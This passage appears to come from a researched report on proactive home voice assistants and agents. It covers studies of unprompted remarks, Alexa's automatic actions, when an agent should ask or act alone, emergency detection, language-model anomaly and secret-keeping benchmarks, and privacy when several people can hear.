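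The preference for grouping is more convincing, because participants compared two versions of the same robot. But the versions differed in grouping, ranking and privacy, so the study can't show how much each contributed. A household would also get far fewer messages than in the study, and at one or two a day there may be nothing to group.

### Drawings of an assistant that interrupts

Storyboards let researchers test remarks that would be hard or unkind to stage in somebody's home. Leon Reicherts, Zargham and colleagues used them for an online survey, *May I Interrupt?* (2021), in which 47 people rated eight short comic strips about an assistant called Jay. The characters had no facial expressions and never reacted, so the drawings wouldn't suggest an answer. Participants scored each scene from 1 to 5 for usefulness, appropriateness, pleasantness and overall impression. The table shows the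 reported overall impressions.

| What the assistant did | Average score |
|---|---|
| Reminded someone who kept snoozing the alarm about a meeting | 3.89 |
| Offered to help set up headphones when a friend was busy | 3.77 |
| Offered to arrange a tyre change, based on past calendar entries | 3.62 |
| Heard an older person cough and offered to arrange a doctor's appointment | 3.51 |
| Settled a disagreement by quoting what the two people had said | 2.53 |
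| Gave away the answer during a quiz | 1.79 |

The researchers included the quiz as a deliberate mistake. In the other two strips, Jay corrected three friends on a point of history and suggested that somebody stop watching a series earlier than they had the night before. The average over all eight strips was 3.07, which implies that these two averaged about 2.7.

People thus liked help with errands and tasks, and disliked comments on what they had said or how they spent their evening. If Jarvis, the meeting agent that corrects factual errors, were used at a dinner table, its corrections would be the less popular kind of remark.

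People don't seem to object to overhearing as such. The strip in which Jay offers to help with the headphones came second, even though Jay could only offer because it had heard one friend ask another. This strip differs from the history lesson in that the friend was too busy to help, so Jay didn't take anyone's place.

Usefulness was a weak guide to whether people would welcome an unprompted remark, so an agent that speaks whenever it has something useful to contribute would often be unwelcome. On average, the scenes scored 3.73 for usefulness but only 2.94 for appropriateness. Overall impressions correlated very strongly with appropriateness (0.93, where 1 is a perfect match) and much less with usefulness (0.52). People who like a scene may rate it highly on everything, which would raise both correlations but wouldn't explain the large gap between them.

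People also disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. Nearly every strip received the highest score from some people and the lowest from others, and they disagreed most about the one on watching a series. Age, gender, experience with voice assistants and owning a smart speaker made no visible difference, though 47 people are too few to rule one out. Ruth can't tell from Owen's age or how much he likes gadgets whether he would mind an unprompted remark.

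About 72% of the participants were under 35, so in the coughing scene most of them were rating a remark made to somebody much older. People may be more willing to have a machine listen to a grandparent's cough than to their own.

### The proactivity dilemma

In a 2022 follow-up, Zargham and colleagues interviewed people to find out why opinions differed so much. They used nine scenes, seven of them adapted from the survey. Participants sorted the scenes by how useful, appropriate and invasive they were, imagined what the characters would do next, and redesigned the ones they liked least.

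Most people had mixed feelings about the same scene, often finding a remark both helpful and too intrusive. Zargham calls this the proactivity dilemma. Designers can't remove the intrusion without losing the help, because both come from the assistant's ability to track what is going on in the room.

People most clearly welcomed unprompted remarks that were urgent. They considered warnings about health risks very useful and cared less about privacy when the matter was serious. Zargham notes that Tabassum and colleagues found the same in 2019, when they asked people to propose services for an assistant that could listen to their conversations. Reminders about upcoming events were also popular, perhaps because people are used to getting them from their phones.

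Except in emergencies, participants wanted the assistant to let the people in the room try to solve a problem before it stepped in. They found it annoying when the assistant answered a question meant for somebody else, but acceptable when that person didn't know the answer. An intervention gate can apply this rule. If Nell asks Owen when the last bus leaves, the agent can wait to answer until Owen says he doesn't know.

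Participants remained divided on corrections, which some called useful and others insulting. Suggestions about healthier habits made people feel patronised. Participants also worried that an assistant that joins in would take away chances for people to interact with each other, such as trying to remember an actor's name together.

All of this comes from people looking at drawings. Drawings have the advantage that they can include an emergency or an intimate quarrel. But someone who considers a scene for a minute is giving it full attention and has nothing else to do, which is nearly the opposite of being interrupted. When Völkel and colleagues asked people to write conversations with a perfect assistant, the assistant spoke first in only 8.3% of them. People may not imagine a perfect assistant interrupting them.

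### How to begin

How a device starts an unprompted exchange affects whether people tolerate it. In a trial run for the dormitory study, the speaker started talking without warning, and one student was so startled that they thought the recording had captured their reaction. The team then added a soft chime of one or two seconds and used a speaker with a gentler sound. The student pairs who tried the new version preferred it, but because the team made both changes at once, either could have helped.

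Miksik and colleagues' robot took about two seconds to rise, turn towards the person and light up before it spoke. Most participants liked this warning, and several complained when the researchers switched it off. Without it, one participant missed the beginning of some updates. The participants had got used to the warning, so they may have minded its absence more than people who had never seen it would.

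Cowan and Edwards describe the access rituals people already use to start talking to somebody who is busy, such as greetings, waves, glances and questions like "do you have a moment?" In their example, a passenger who wants the driver's attention watches the road, chooses words to suit, and drops the politeness if a lorry is braking ahead. Edwards, Doyle and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing Perceptions of Static and Adaptive Proactive Speech Agents* that designers had not yet applied research on such interruptions to agents that interrupt. They compared people's views of a version that didn't adapt and a prototype that varied its speech according to the urgency of the message and the difficulty of the task it was interrupting.

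The participants in the 2022 interviews mostly expected an assistant to ask before it spoke. They suggested a name ("Excuse me, Alex"), a polite question, a sound or a light. They considered spoken openings the most distracting and lights the least, though lights are easy to miss. When other people are present, using a name lets them know they can carry on talking.

Based on these answers, Zargham proposes that the assistant open in two steps. It first signals that it has something to mention and waits for approval. It then names the topic and waits again before it goes on. In an urgent case, it can merge the steps or skip the second. For the traffic report, the speaker would chime and Ruth would say yes. The speaker would then mention tomorrow's drive, and it would report the traffic once Ruth told it to go ahead.

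Asking for approval twice is courteous, but it is a lot of conversation for one fact. Each request also gives the device a chance to mishear the answer, which the trial in 13 homes suggests would happen often. If, for illustration, the device misunderstood one answer in ten, 19% of its remarks would be preceded by at least one misunderstanding. The device could also mistake other talk for approval, as the Echo in Portland did.

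It may be kinder to make a short remark without asking permission first. A chime followed by "Ruth, heavy traffic on your route tomorrow" takes a few seconds and needs no answer. Asking first makes more sense when the content is long or personal, or requires a decision. This remains a guess, because the interviewees said which openings they preferred without hearing them in use.

The length of a remark matters too. Miksik and colleagues' robot read out whole emails and news items, and participants found it hard to pay attention. They asked for summaries and for ways to skip, pause, repeat and filter the content.

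Wording can make a remark sound like a suggestion or an order. In the survey, strips in which Jay offered help scored better than those in which it stepped in without offering. But those strips also differed in topic and in who was present, so the wording may not be the reason. A later study that Zargham describes tested wording alone by giving people two versions of each scene, one neutral and one humorous. Humour brought no consistent improvement. About half of the participants disliked it and mostly found the humorous assistant less useful and more invasive. Others enjoyed the jokes and found those scenes less invasive. Participants warned against joking about health, work or money. Because tastes differ, a joke is riskier at Ruth's table, where four people would hear it.

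### What a week with a friendly speaker leaves out

People who lived with a device were more relaxed about it than people who only imagined one. In the dormitories, most students had no concerns about a speaker that photographed their room every few seconds and recorded a minute of sound after each question. In the survey, 12 of the 47 participants raised doubts about privacy, although the researchers had told them that Jay processed everything on the device.

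The students said they stopped worrying because they trusted the researchers and the university's ethics rules, so their experience does not show that trying such a device is enough to reassure people. They also knew that the pictures recorded only blurred changes, though one still thought about the camera while changing clothes. People who buy a speaker from a company have no ethics board to rely on, and in the 2022 interviews, fear that companies would misuse personal data was the main obstacle to accepting such assistants.

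Novelty may have helped as well. Several students called the speaker a friend after seven days, and one compared it to a pet and found the room a bit empty after it was gone. Cha and colleagues suggest that such attachment could make people uneasy about refusing to talk. If so, some students said yes out of politeness. Another student felt no obligation to answer something so robotic, and a third said she would stop responding if she got the slightest feeling that it was following a routine. Almost anyone would get that feeling from an agent that mentioned the traffic every evening for a year.

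The students and their roommates had also volunteered, so none of them was in Petra's position of hearing from a device that somebody else had chosen. Dormitory rooms have no kitchens, so the study covers snacking but not cooking or family dinners.

These studies are easiest to misread on advertising. To explain what the speaker might want to talk about, Cha and colleagues gave three examples based on popular Amazon services: an offer to reorder toilet paper, news of a sale, and a new film with an offer to book tickets. All three end in a purchase, but no student heard a sales pitch. The speaker asked its question, recorded the answer and said nothing more. Students might have answered later questions differently after a real pitch or two, so the 53% can't be taken as the share of moments when people are happy to hear one.

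None of the eight strips in the survey showed an advertisement. The closest was Jay's offer of a tyre change, which people liked. Jay made the offer because the calendar showed that the user had arranged one before. The survey did not cover whether people would still have liked it if the garage had paid for the mention. Amazon's example of Alexa+ taking the initiative, mentioning that a gift the user wanted is now on sale, raises the same question. Miksik and colleagues expected the number of spoken updates to grow once advertisers found ways to attract "ears".

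## Acting in the home without being asked

Unlike an unwanted remark, which is over in seconds, an unwanted action may go unnoticed for hours. Some actions are easy to reverse, such as switching off a lamp, but a call to the police can't be taken back. Amazon lets Alexa adjust lights and heating by itself if customers agree, but has been more cautious about door locks, purchases and emergency calls.

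### How Hunches guesses what a household wants

Hunches is an Alexa feature that guesses when something at home is amiss. According to Amazon Science's *The science behind Hunches*, several models contribute to each automatic action by estimating how light it is, whether the customers have gone to sleep or left home, and which devices Alexa should control.

To choose the devices, Amazon trained a neural network to predict whether a device would be on at a randomly chosen time. The network condenses a device's past use, name and group into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for devices people use in similar ways. Porch lights have similar embeddings because people leave them on for long stretches, and a light called "First Light" can have a similar one because its owner uses it like a porch light. The network learns from many customers, so it can make guesses even for somebody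 who owns a single smart bulb.

A model can predict that the hall light is usually off by midnight without showing that anyone wants Alexa to turn it off. Amazon therefore trained another model to predict whether a customer would accept a particular hunch. That prediction is a better guide to what customers want, but someone who accepts Alexa's offer to turn off the light may still object if Alexa does it without asking.

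Alexa may also have little evidence about who is at home. Amazon told device makers that Alexa learns partly from when people speak to it and when they use their smart devices. Nell does neither while she reads in the kitchen, so Alexa could fail to detect that she is home. Visitors cause a different problem because they use the house in ways that don't appear in its past data. Suppose a smart plug in the spare room usually powers a lamp that is off by eleven. If Petra uses the plug for a machine that helps her breathe while she sleeps, the data will look as if somebody has left the lamp on.

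### When Alexa asks and when it acts alone

At first, automatic actions covered only lights, plugs and thermostats, according to the Tom's Guide article *Alexa now acts on 'Hunches' to adjust your smart home*. A customer could let Alexa adjust the heating but keep control of the lamps. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* describes separate settings for lights, for plugs and switches, and for groups of devices. Alexa also groups devices automatically unless the customer turns this off, so a group can change without anyone in the house choosing to change it.

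Ruth could set one heating temperature for when Alexa estimates that people are asleep and another for when they are out, according to Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches*. Many thermostats already follow a schedule, and two systems adjusting the same heating could undo each other's changes. Amazon gave thermostat makers a way to prevent this. With Honeywell Home thermostats, turning on Hunches switches off the thermostat's own schedule, and setting a new schedule disables Hunches.

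Amazon took a more cautious approach to doors. In 2022 it announced alerts for signs of trouble, such as an unlocked front door when nobody is home. The alert could go to the owner's phone or car, and the owner could then ask Alexa to lock the door, as *Alexa Unleashes Personalized Routines, AI Storytelling for Kids and More Smart Home* (2022) reported.

According to Amazon, Ruth can stop the suggestions in the app or by saying "Disable Hunches". She can turn off automatic actions by category in the app, and automatic heating actions on the thermostat's own page. If Alexa turns off the light while Petra is in the room, she can probably find a switch, but she won't know which feature did it or who could stop it from happening again.

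It is hard to say how often Alexa acts on a guess. Amazon Science reports that Alexa starts one in four smart-home interactions, and Amazon (2023) puts its share of smart-home actions at 40%. But the first figure, and probably the second, includes Routines, which are standing instructions from customers, such as to turn on a lamp at seven every evening.

Alexa+ also learns customers' preferences and suggests Routines, such as brewing coffee when the morning alarm goes off, according to Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026). If a customer accepts a suggestion, Alexa+ runs the Routine from then on without asking again. This spares people a question every morning, but the Routine continues even after their habits change.

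### Six people who preferred a question

In 2024, researchers in South Korea published a study of how an assistant could act unprompted and still leave people in control. They used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automated system. Six people aged 22 to 30 each spent about two and a half hours alone in a furnished studio flat with a smart speaker, a television, lights, blinds and a robot vacuum. A different design student played the assistant for each participant from an off-site control room. The students watched through four cameras, typed what the speaker should say, and could have any of the devices switched on or off.

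The users believed the assistant was software in development. It made 180 unprompted remarks, about 30 to each person, or one every five minutes. More than a third came while the user was busy with an activity, yet nobody reported being annoyed. Many of these remarks helped with the activity, for example by giving the next step in a pasta recipe. That may explain why the results differed from those of the dormitory study, in which students who were working mostly refused a conversation with no particular topic.

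The design students never operated a device without asking first, and all six users said afterwards that they wanted it that way, even when the right action seemed obvious. One was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He said the suggestion was exactly what he wanted, but he didn't want the assistant to lower the volume without permission, because people differ in what they find loud. Another had put on a film while a song was still playing. She accepted the assistant's offer to stop the music, but said she might occasionally want both and would then have to turn the music back on.

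People often refused an offer only because the moment was wrong. One woman told the assistant to leave the television on because she might soon watch it again, but she wanted it to make the same offer in the future. A system that learns from refusals, as the acceptance model behind Hunches presumably does, could stop making offers that people value.

The users' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. None of them experienced an assistant that acted silently, so they had to imagine one for comparison. The design students had been told to respect users' control, which probably encouraged the students to ask first. The researchers also interviewed each user alongside the person who had just spent hours trying to help, which may have discouraged complaints. Novelty may have made the users more positive too, as in the dormitories. The users were also alone in the flat, and one said that in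 company he would want fewer suggestions or only answers to his requests.

### Asking, announcing or acting silently

An agent that has decided to act can ask first, act and tell people, or act without telling anyone. The table compares some actions by how easily people can undo them, how long the actions can wait, and who suffers if the agent is wrong. The defaults in the last column are a judgement about ordinary homes, and nobody has tested them as a set.

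| Action | Can people undo it? | How long can it wait? | Who bears a mistake? | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off a lamp | At once | All night | Anyone left in the dark | Act silently, once the household has agreed |
| Lower the heating | Within an hour or so | Hours | Whoever is still up | Act and keep a visible record, once the household has agreed |
| Lock the front door | Easily from inside | Minutes | Anyone outside without a key | Ask |
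| Buy something | Often, with some effort | Usually days | Whoever pays | Ask |
| Send a message | No, once somebody has read it | Usually hours | The sender and anyone it mentions | Ask |
| Turn off the hob | At once, though the meal may suffer | Minutes | The cook | Ask, then act and announce it |
| Call emergency services | Only in part | Seconds or minutes | The household, and others who need an ambulance | Depends on the danger |

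An action is reversible in practice only if the person it harms notices it and knows how to undo it. An assistant can tolerably turn off a lamp without saying so, because anyone sitting in the room will notice the dark and can usually switch the lamp back on. Silence is a bigger problem when the assistant turns off an oven, because there is no obvious sign that the oven has gone cold.

Asking has a similar weakness, because the person who answers may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. If Ruth is at work and uses her phone to approve the agent's request to lock the front door, Nell may come home without a key and be locked out. The request would be better if it included who is still out, when the agent has that information.

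Purchases are easier in this respect, because the person who pays can be the one who approves. Amazon's 2026 announcement describes voice purchases through Amazon Wallet, using the payment method saved in the customer's account. In its example, Alexa+ recommends films and completes the ticket purchase when the customer is ready. The customer still approves the purchase, but the company that runs the agent may profit from suggesting it. In the same announcement, Amazon promises companies that Alexa+ will present them to customers "in the moments when customers need them". This incentive is a reason to ask before a purchase, in addition to the price.

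Sending a message requires care even when its content seems harmless. In 2018, an Echo asked a couple to confirm a message, mistook other talk for their answer, and sent their conversation to a contact. Confirming with a tap on a phone is much safer than confirming by voice for anything that leaves the home.

### The hob is on and the kitchen is empty

Owen puts a stew on the hob and goes upstairs. The hob has been on for forty minutes, and the kitchen motion sensor has detected nobody for fifteen. Suppose the agent can turn the hob off. It can't tell whether Owen has forgotten the stew or is letting it simmer. Simmering is the more common reason for a hot hob in an empty kitchen.

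Wrongly leaving the hob on could cause a fire and endanger everyone in the house, while wrongly turning it off would delay lunch. The agent should therefore be willing to turn it off even if Owen probably hasn't forgotten it. But unless there is smoke or another sign of immediate danger, the agent has a minute or two to ask first. It could message Owen and Ruth and speak through any speaker upstairs. If Owen replies that he is coming down, the agent can leave the stew cooking, having interrupted him only once.

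If nobody replies, the agent should turn the hob off and announce it in the kitchen and on both phones. Silence makes it more likely that nobody is looking after the pan, though it would be no reason to go ahead with a purchase. The announcement matters because Owen might otherwise return two hours later, assume the meat has been cooking all that time, and serve it.

A misheard answer is much more dangerous if it leaves the hob on than if it turns the hob off. Wrongly detecting permission to turn it off delays lunch, but mistaking a line from the television for "leave it on" keeps the pan on the heat with nobody there. The agent could therefore accept any answer as a reason to turn the hob off, but require a tap on a phone or somebody in the kitchen before leaving it on. It should never turn the hob back on remotely, since somebody may have put a tea towel on it.

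If smoke is already rising, the agent should turn off the hob first and speak afterwards. Asking first would benefit Owen very little, and the delay might seriously harm the household.

### Can a language model tell that something is wrong?

A timer and a motion sensor are enough to detect a hob left on in an empty kitchen. It is harder to write rules in advance for unusual combinations of devices, but a language model might recognise them. In *SmartBench*, Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 4,400 descriptions of homes, half of them normal and half abnormal. The abnormal descriptions included homes where the heater and the air conditioning were both on, a door was unlocked while everyone was out, or a humidifier was running while the air grew drier.

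The benchmark has two kinds of test. Snapshots give the state of 62 devices at one moment. Sequences list an average of about 400 device changes over time, with a short description of who lives in the home, such as a night-shift worker. The researchers took normal behaviour from records of real homes and had GPT-5 write more. They then made small changes to these normal cases to create the abnormal ones. The table shows how many abnormal cases each model caught and how many normal ones it wrongly flagged.

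| Model | Snapshots: caught | Snapshots: false alarms | Sequences: caught | Sequences: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69% | 5.5% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85% | 30% | 80% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 47% | 91% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 42% | 59% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37% | 7% | 51% | 44% |

GPT-5 had the fewest false alarms on snapshots. This may partly be because it wrote some of the normal snapshots, and a model may be less likely to flag a scene that it wrote as normal. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught nearly all the abnormal sequences, but only because it flagged most of the normal ones too.

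Real problems are much rarer at home than in the benchmark. Suppose an agent checks Ruth's home every hour, or 168 times a week, and a real problem is present at one of those checks. With GPT-5's snapshot scores, the agent would raise about nine false alarms a week and catch the real problem in about two weeks out of three. With Gemini 3 Pro's scores, it would raise about 50 false alarms a week. The false alarms would probably cluster, because a harmless arrangement that triggers one at nine o'clock is often still there at ten.

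Nine mistaken actions would be worse than nine mistaken notes on a phone, because they would make the house hard to live in. The agent might also act on the wrong device. Zou and colleagues compared the devices each model identified as the cause with those actually responsible, then divided the number of devices on both lists by the number on at least one. If the hob is the problem and a model names the hob and the extractor fan, it scores 0.5. The best average score was 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on sequences. These averages may include cases that a model missed altogether, which would lower them. Even so, an agent shouldn't choose which device to turn off if it can't reliably identify the faulty one.

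The models' explanations were better, though still unreliable. GPT-5-mini compared each explanation with the correct one and rated Gemini 3 Pro's acceptable for 74% of the abnormal snapshots, the highest share of any model. In a small test of 50 snapshots and 50 sequences, worked examples raised the models' average F1 score to 81% on snapshots and 71% on sequences.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models at the end of 2026. But even a newer model would have to flag fewer than 0.6% of normal snapshots, about a ninth of GPT-5's rate, to raise no more than one false alarm a week when checking hourly. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether people want anything done about an abnormal state. For example, someone may have opened a window with the heating on to clear the smell of fish from the kitchen.

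### When the agent overhears danger

If a customer turns on the alerts in Alexa Emergency Assist, an Echo listens for smoke alarms, carbon monoxide alarms and breaking glass, according to Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs*. When it detects one, Alexa sends the customer's phone an alert with a recording of the sound. The customer can then listen live through the Echo and decide whether to tap an icon to call for emergency help. Amazon warns that the feature may miss some alarms.

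Amazon Science's *The science behind an Amazon Echo feature that helped save a puppy* describes a related feature, Alexa Guard. Guard checked sounds in two stages, as an Echo does for its wake word, to distinguish a smoke alarm from sounds such as a microwave's beep. Alarms are relatively easy to recognize because manufacturers design them to sound distinctive. A fall or a fight is harder to recognize because it can sound like many other things, including television.

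Leaving the call to Ruth prevents many false alarms from reaching the emergency services. But it doesn't help if her phone is off or if she is the person on the floor. An agent that could call by itself would be most valuable when nobody in the house can. Emergencies are also where people have most consistently welcomed assistants acting without being asked.

Asking first works well when someone may have fallen. After a thud and a cry, the agent could ask whether Ruth is all right and say that it will phone the neighbour in thirty seconds. It cancels the call if she answers. Silence makes it more likely that she is hurt, but only if the agent has other evidence that somebody is there, because a television showing a fall in an empty room could also produce a thud and a cry followed by no answer.

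Even rare mistakes become a public problem when many homes have these agents. If a million homes had agents that could call the police, and each agent made one mistaken call every ten years, the police would receive 100,000 such calls a year, or about 270 a day. Unexpected police visits would frighten households, and people elsewhere might wait longer for help. For a suspected fall, calling a neighbour first would avoid most of this harm.

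Violence is much harder to handle, because asking aloud would tell the attacker that the device was listening. A silent alert to the account holder, who may be the attacker, could be worse. Calling the police avoids both problems, but it takes the decision away from the victim, who may have good reason to expect retaliation once the officers leave. But some victims can't reach a phone, and an agent that never intervened would leave them without help.

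As a partial solution, a person at risk could choose a phrase in advance that makes the agent call someone she trusts. The agent would then be following a standing instruction, and detecting one agreed phrase is much easier than judging whether a quarrel has become dangerous. This would fail if the attacker controlled the account, because they could find the phrase in its settings.

Trust matters for safety as well as comfort. If people expect the speaker to report what they say, some will unplug it, and then it can't help after a fall.

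Suppose the agent hears Nell tell a friend that she has smoked cannabis. Ruth might well want to know. One parent in research by Luria and colleagues (2020) wanted parenting advice only when she asked for it, but immediate notice if her teenager drank beer. But Nell may have been joking or talking about somebody else, and a mistaken report would hurt her. Even an accurate report could harm her relationship with her parents, and the remark isn't urgent, so the agent should keep quiet. If Nell had taken something and nobody could wake her, the agent should get help, as it would after a fall, even if that revealed what she had taken.

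*The Jiminy Advisor* (2023), by Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and colleagues, proposes a way to handle disagreements like this among a system's users, its manufacturer and the law. The system represents each party's norms as rules and uses them to build arguments for and against an action. It first checks whether the arguments settle the matter, for instance because one defeats another. If they don't, it combines the parties' norms, which may produce an argument that none of them had alone. If that fails too, it applies rules about whose view should prevail in the circumstances.

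This is easier to inspect than a single threshold, because the system can show which argument won. But somebody has to write the rules about whose view prevails, and in Nell's case those rules would largely decide the outcome. The designers would also have to count Nell as a party separate from Ruth, or the system would miss the conflict. Reasoning about norms also can't correct a misheard sentence.

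### What developers ask of their models

An agent that runs a home may be built on a general-purpose language model, and the companies that build these models publish documents describing how they want the models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that a model working as an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the world. For example, if Ruth asks it to get the house ready for the night, it has to decide what that includes. It could reasonably guess that she wants the lamps off, but not that she wants Nell's alarm cancelled.

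The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways to reduce the harm from a model's errors, including limiting side effects, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. In a home, that favours asking or announcing over acting silently. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue, which would be a useful rule for an agent that can suggest purchases.

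OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to determine whether instructions from OpenAI, developers or users apply when they conflict. If a hob is left on in an empty kitchen, nobody has given an instruction, so the agent has to infer what people would want. Even when there are instructions, somebody has to decide who counts as a user. Ruth might set the heating to go down at ten and Owen might then tell the agent to leave it on, while Petra, who is cold, may not have spoken to the agent at all.

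Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific about reporting. Anthropic asks Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting human misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough, that mistakes could do serious harm, and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports. By that standard, an agent built on Claude shouldn't phone the police about Nell's cannabis. Anthropic does ask Claude to refer users to emergency services when life is at risk, but that doesn't help if the only person in the kitchen is unconscious.

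The constitution also allows for several users with different authority, such as one person in charge of a project's design and another in charge of its resources. Families rarely divide authority over a kitchen that clearly. Ruth controls the account, Owen is cooking the stew, and Nell is the one who will be at home if the agent makes a mistake.

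## What may be said aloud when others can hear

Everyone in the room can hear a loudspeaker, so even a helpful reminder to one person discloses its contents to the others. For example, while the household is at breakfast on Sunday, the kitchen speaker reminds Ruth of her appointment at the breast clinic on Tuesday. The reminder is correct and Ruth needs it, but she hadn't yet told Owen about the appointment, and now he, her daughter and her guest all know. An intervention gate that only waited for a pause in the conversation would have allowed the reminder.

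### Four messages at one table

The speaker might have four things to tell the household that morning, and each should reach different people.

| Message | Who may hear it | Who shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth has a clinic appointment on Tuesday | Ruth | Owen, Nell and Petra, until Ruth tells them |
| The guitar for Nell's birthday arrives tomorrow | Ruth, Owen and Petra | Nell |
| Ruth's pay has arrived, with the amount | Ruth and Owen | Petra, and perhaps Nell |
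| There is a new article on panic attacks, which Nell searched for last week | Nell | Everyone else, unless Nell decides otherwise |

*Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home* (Luria, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports on discussions of situations like these with 54 people from 18 families, using illustrated scenes. The families agreed that an agent shouldn't mention a child's surprise party while the child is in the room. The paper also advises against bringing up money or medical matters in front of guests. As a first step, it suggests that agents adapt when children or people from outside the home are present.

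That would keep the pay notice from Petra and the guitar from Nell. It wouldn't keep the appointment from Owen, who is an adult and lives there, or Nell's search from Ruth, who controls the account.

### Contextual integrity as a test

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, fits these cases well. In this theory, privacy means that information moves according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. *IDP-Bench* (2026) lists five things to look at: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type it is, and on what conditions it is passed on.

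The clinic sent Ruth the date of her appointment on the understanding that it would tell nobody else. When the speaker reads the date aloud, the information and its subject stay the same, but there are three new recipients and the condition no longer holds, so the disclosure fails the test. If Ruth collapsed and the agent told a paramedic which medicines she takes, that disclosure would pass, even though a list of medicines is more intimate than a date.

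Many systems use a simpler rule based only on the type of information. *PerceptFence* (2026), for example, describes a safeguard for assistants that can see a user's screen, which blocks whole categories of content unless the user has allowed them. A speaker that never read out health messages would have kept Ruth's appointment private, but it would still have announced the guitar delivery, because that notice is sensitive only if Nell hears it. *PerceptFence* also cites research by Apthorpe and colleagues, who found that people's views on what a smart-home device may share with other companies depend on who receives the data and why.

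A designer can use contextual integrity to work out which questions to ask, but the household has to answer them. Couples differ in how much they tell each other about their health. Ruth may think her pay is none of Petra's business, while Owen mentions his over breakfast.

### Finding out who can hear

To apply such a test, the agent needs to know who is in the room. Voice profiles are the most familiar method. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Homebot*, describe how this works in an open-source home assistant that people can run on their own equipment. Homebot turns a short stretch of speech into an embedding of the voice and compares it with samples that members of the household have recorded:

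similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Here *a* is the embedding of the new speech and *b* is the embedding of a stored sample. The score is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Homebot finds the member with the highest score and attaches that person's name to the request if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it labels the speaker a guest.

Suppose the threshold for matching a voice is 0.70. Ruth has a cold and scores 0.64, so Homebot treats her as a guest. Nell sounds like her mother and scores 0.73 against Ruth's samples but only 0.71 against her own, so Homebot identifies her as Ruth. Raising the threshold to 0.75 would prevent the second mistake but make the first more common. Ye and colleagues give no error rates. They plan to give Homebot separate long-term memories for different members, but it doesn't have them yet.

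A voice profile can identify the person who makes a request, but an unprompted reminder doesn't follow a request. If Petra is reading the newspaper in silence, the assistant has no voice to compare with its stored profiles.

Other sensors fill only part of this gap. A motion sensor can detect that somebody is in the kitchen, but can't tell Petra from Ruth. The home's wireless network can show where Nell's phone is, but she may have left it upstairs. Cameras do better. Miksik and colleagues' robot learned its users' faces while they moved around the room. It scanned its surroundings at intervals and whenever it heard something like a door or footsteps. Even so, one participant noticed that the door was open while the robot talked, so people outside could have heard it. A camera would also miss Ruth's mother, who is on speakerphone.

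The agent would also need to know what the others have already heard, and no sensor measures that. It could try to infer this from past conversations, but it would have to store who told what to whom. More knowledge can also make an agent less discreet. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) reports on agents that several people share in a virtual 3D environment. Giving the models profiles of several users helped them identify people but also led them to use more information that nobody had revealed in the conversation.

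Recognising the people in a room also means collecting data about them. To label Petra a guest, Homebot has to make an embedding of her voice. A log of who was in the kitchen would show that she stayed the weekend, and she may not want the husband she has left to know that. Luria and colleagues urge caution because sensing who is present would probably expose information that people don't want the service's provider to have. Processing the sound at home and deleting the embedding immediately would reduce the risk. The next section discusses whether Petra must agree to any of this.

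### Keeping a secret from the right person

An agent that can tell people apart must also use that knowledge. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether speech models do. In each test, one person tells the model a secret, and later either the same person or somebody else asks about it. In the easiest version, the person has told the model to tell nobody. In the next, the person has asked the model to keep the secret between the two of them, so it should answer that person and refuse everyone else. In the hardest, the person gives no instruction, and the model has to infer that, say, a worry about medical results is private. The table shows how often models responded correctly in English.

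| Model | "Tell nobody" | "Just between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 66% | 55% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Kimi-Audio, with extra training | 88% | 84% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speakers labelled | 97% | 88% | 85% |

Guessing would score about 50% in the last two columns, so Kimi-Audio got no useful information from the voices until Wang and colleagues trained it on this task. With no instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed the secret in 31% of the cases where someone other than its owner asked. Its published scores imply that it also refused the owner more than a third of the time.

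Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of common sense rather than difficulty processing voices. Their figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest otherwise, since its score in the hardest test rose by 30 points when it received labelled text. Its score in the "just between us" test fell from 66% to 61% when the other person sounded like the secret's owner. Most of the audio was synthetic, but a smaller test with recordings of 18 volunteers gave broadly similar results.

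These models date from 2025 or earlier. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in September. In one part of the benchmark, somebody has told the assistant to keep certain facts from a particular person, who then asks about them. One example is almost the same as Nell's guitar. A parent orders a surprise present, and the daughter asks what is in the parcel. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 85% of these cases correctly in English but only 53% in Mandarin. GPT Realtime 2.1, at its best setting, managed 83% in English and 72% in Mandarin. Not every failure was a leak, because the assistant also failed if it neglected a task it should have carried out.

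Mishearing was no longer the main problem for the strongest models. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the audio with a transcript that named each speaker, two Gemini models still failed 10–22% of the cases involving secrets or permission.

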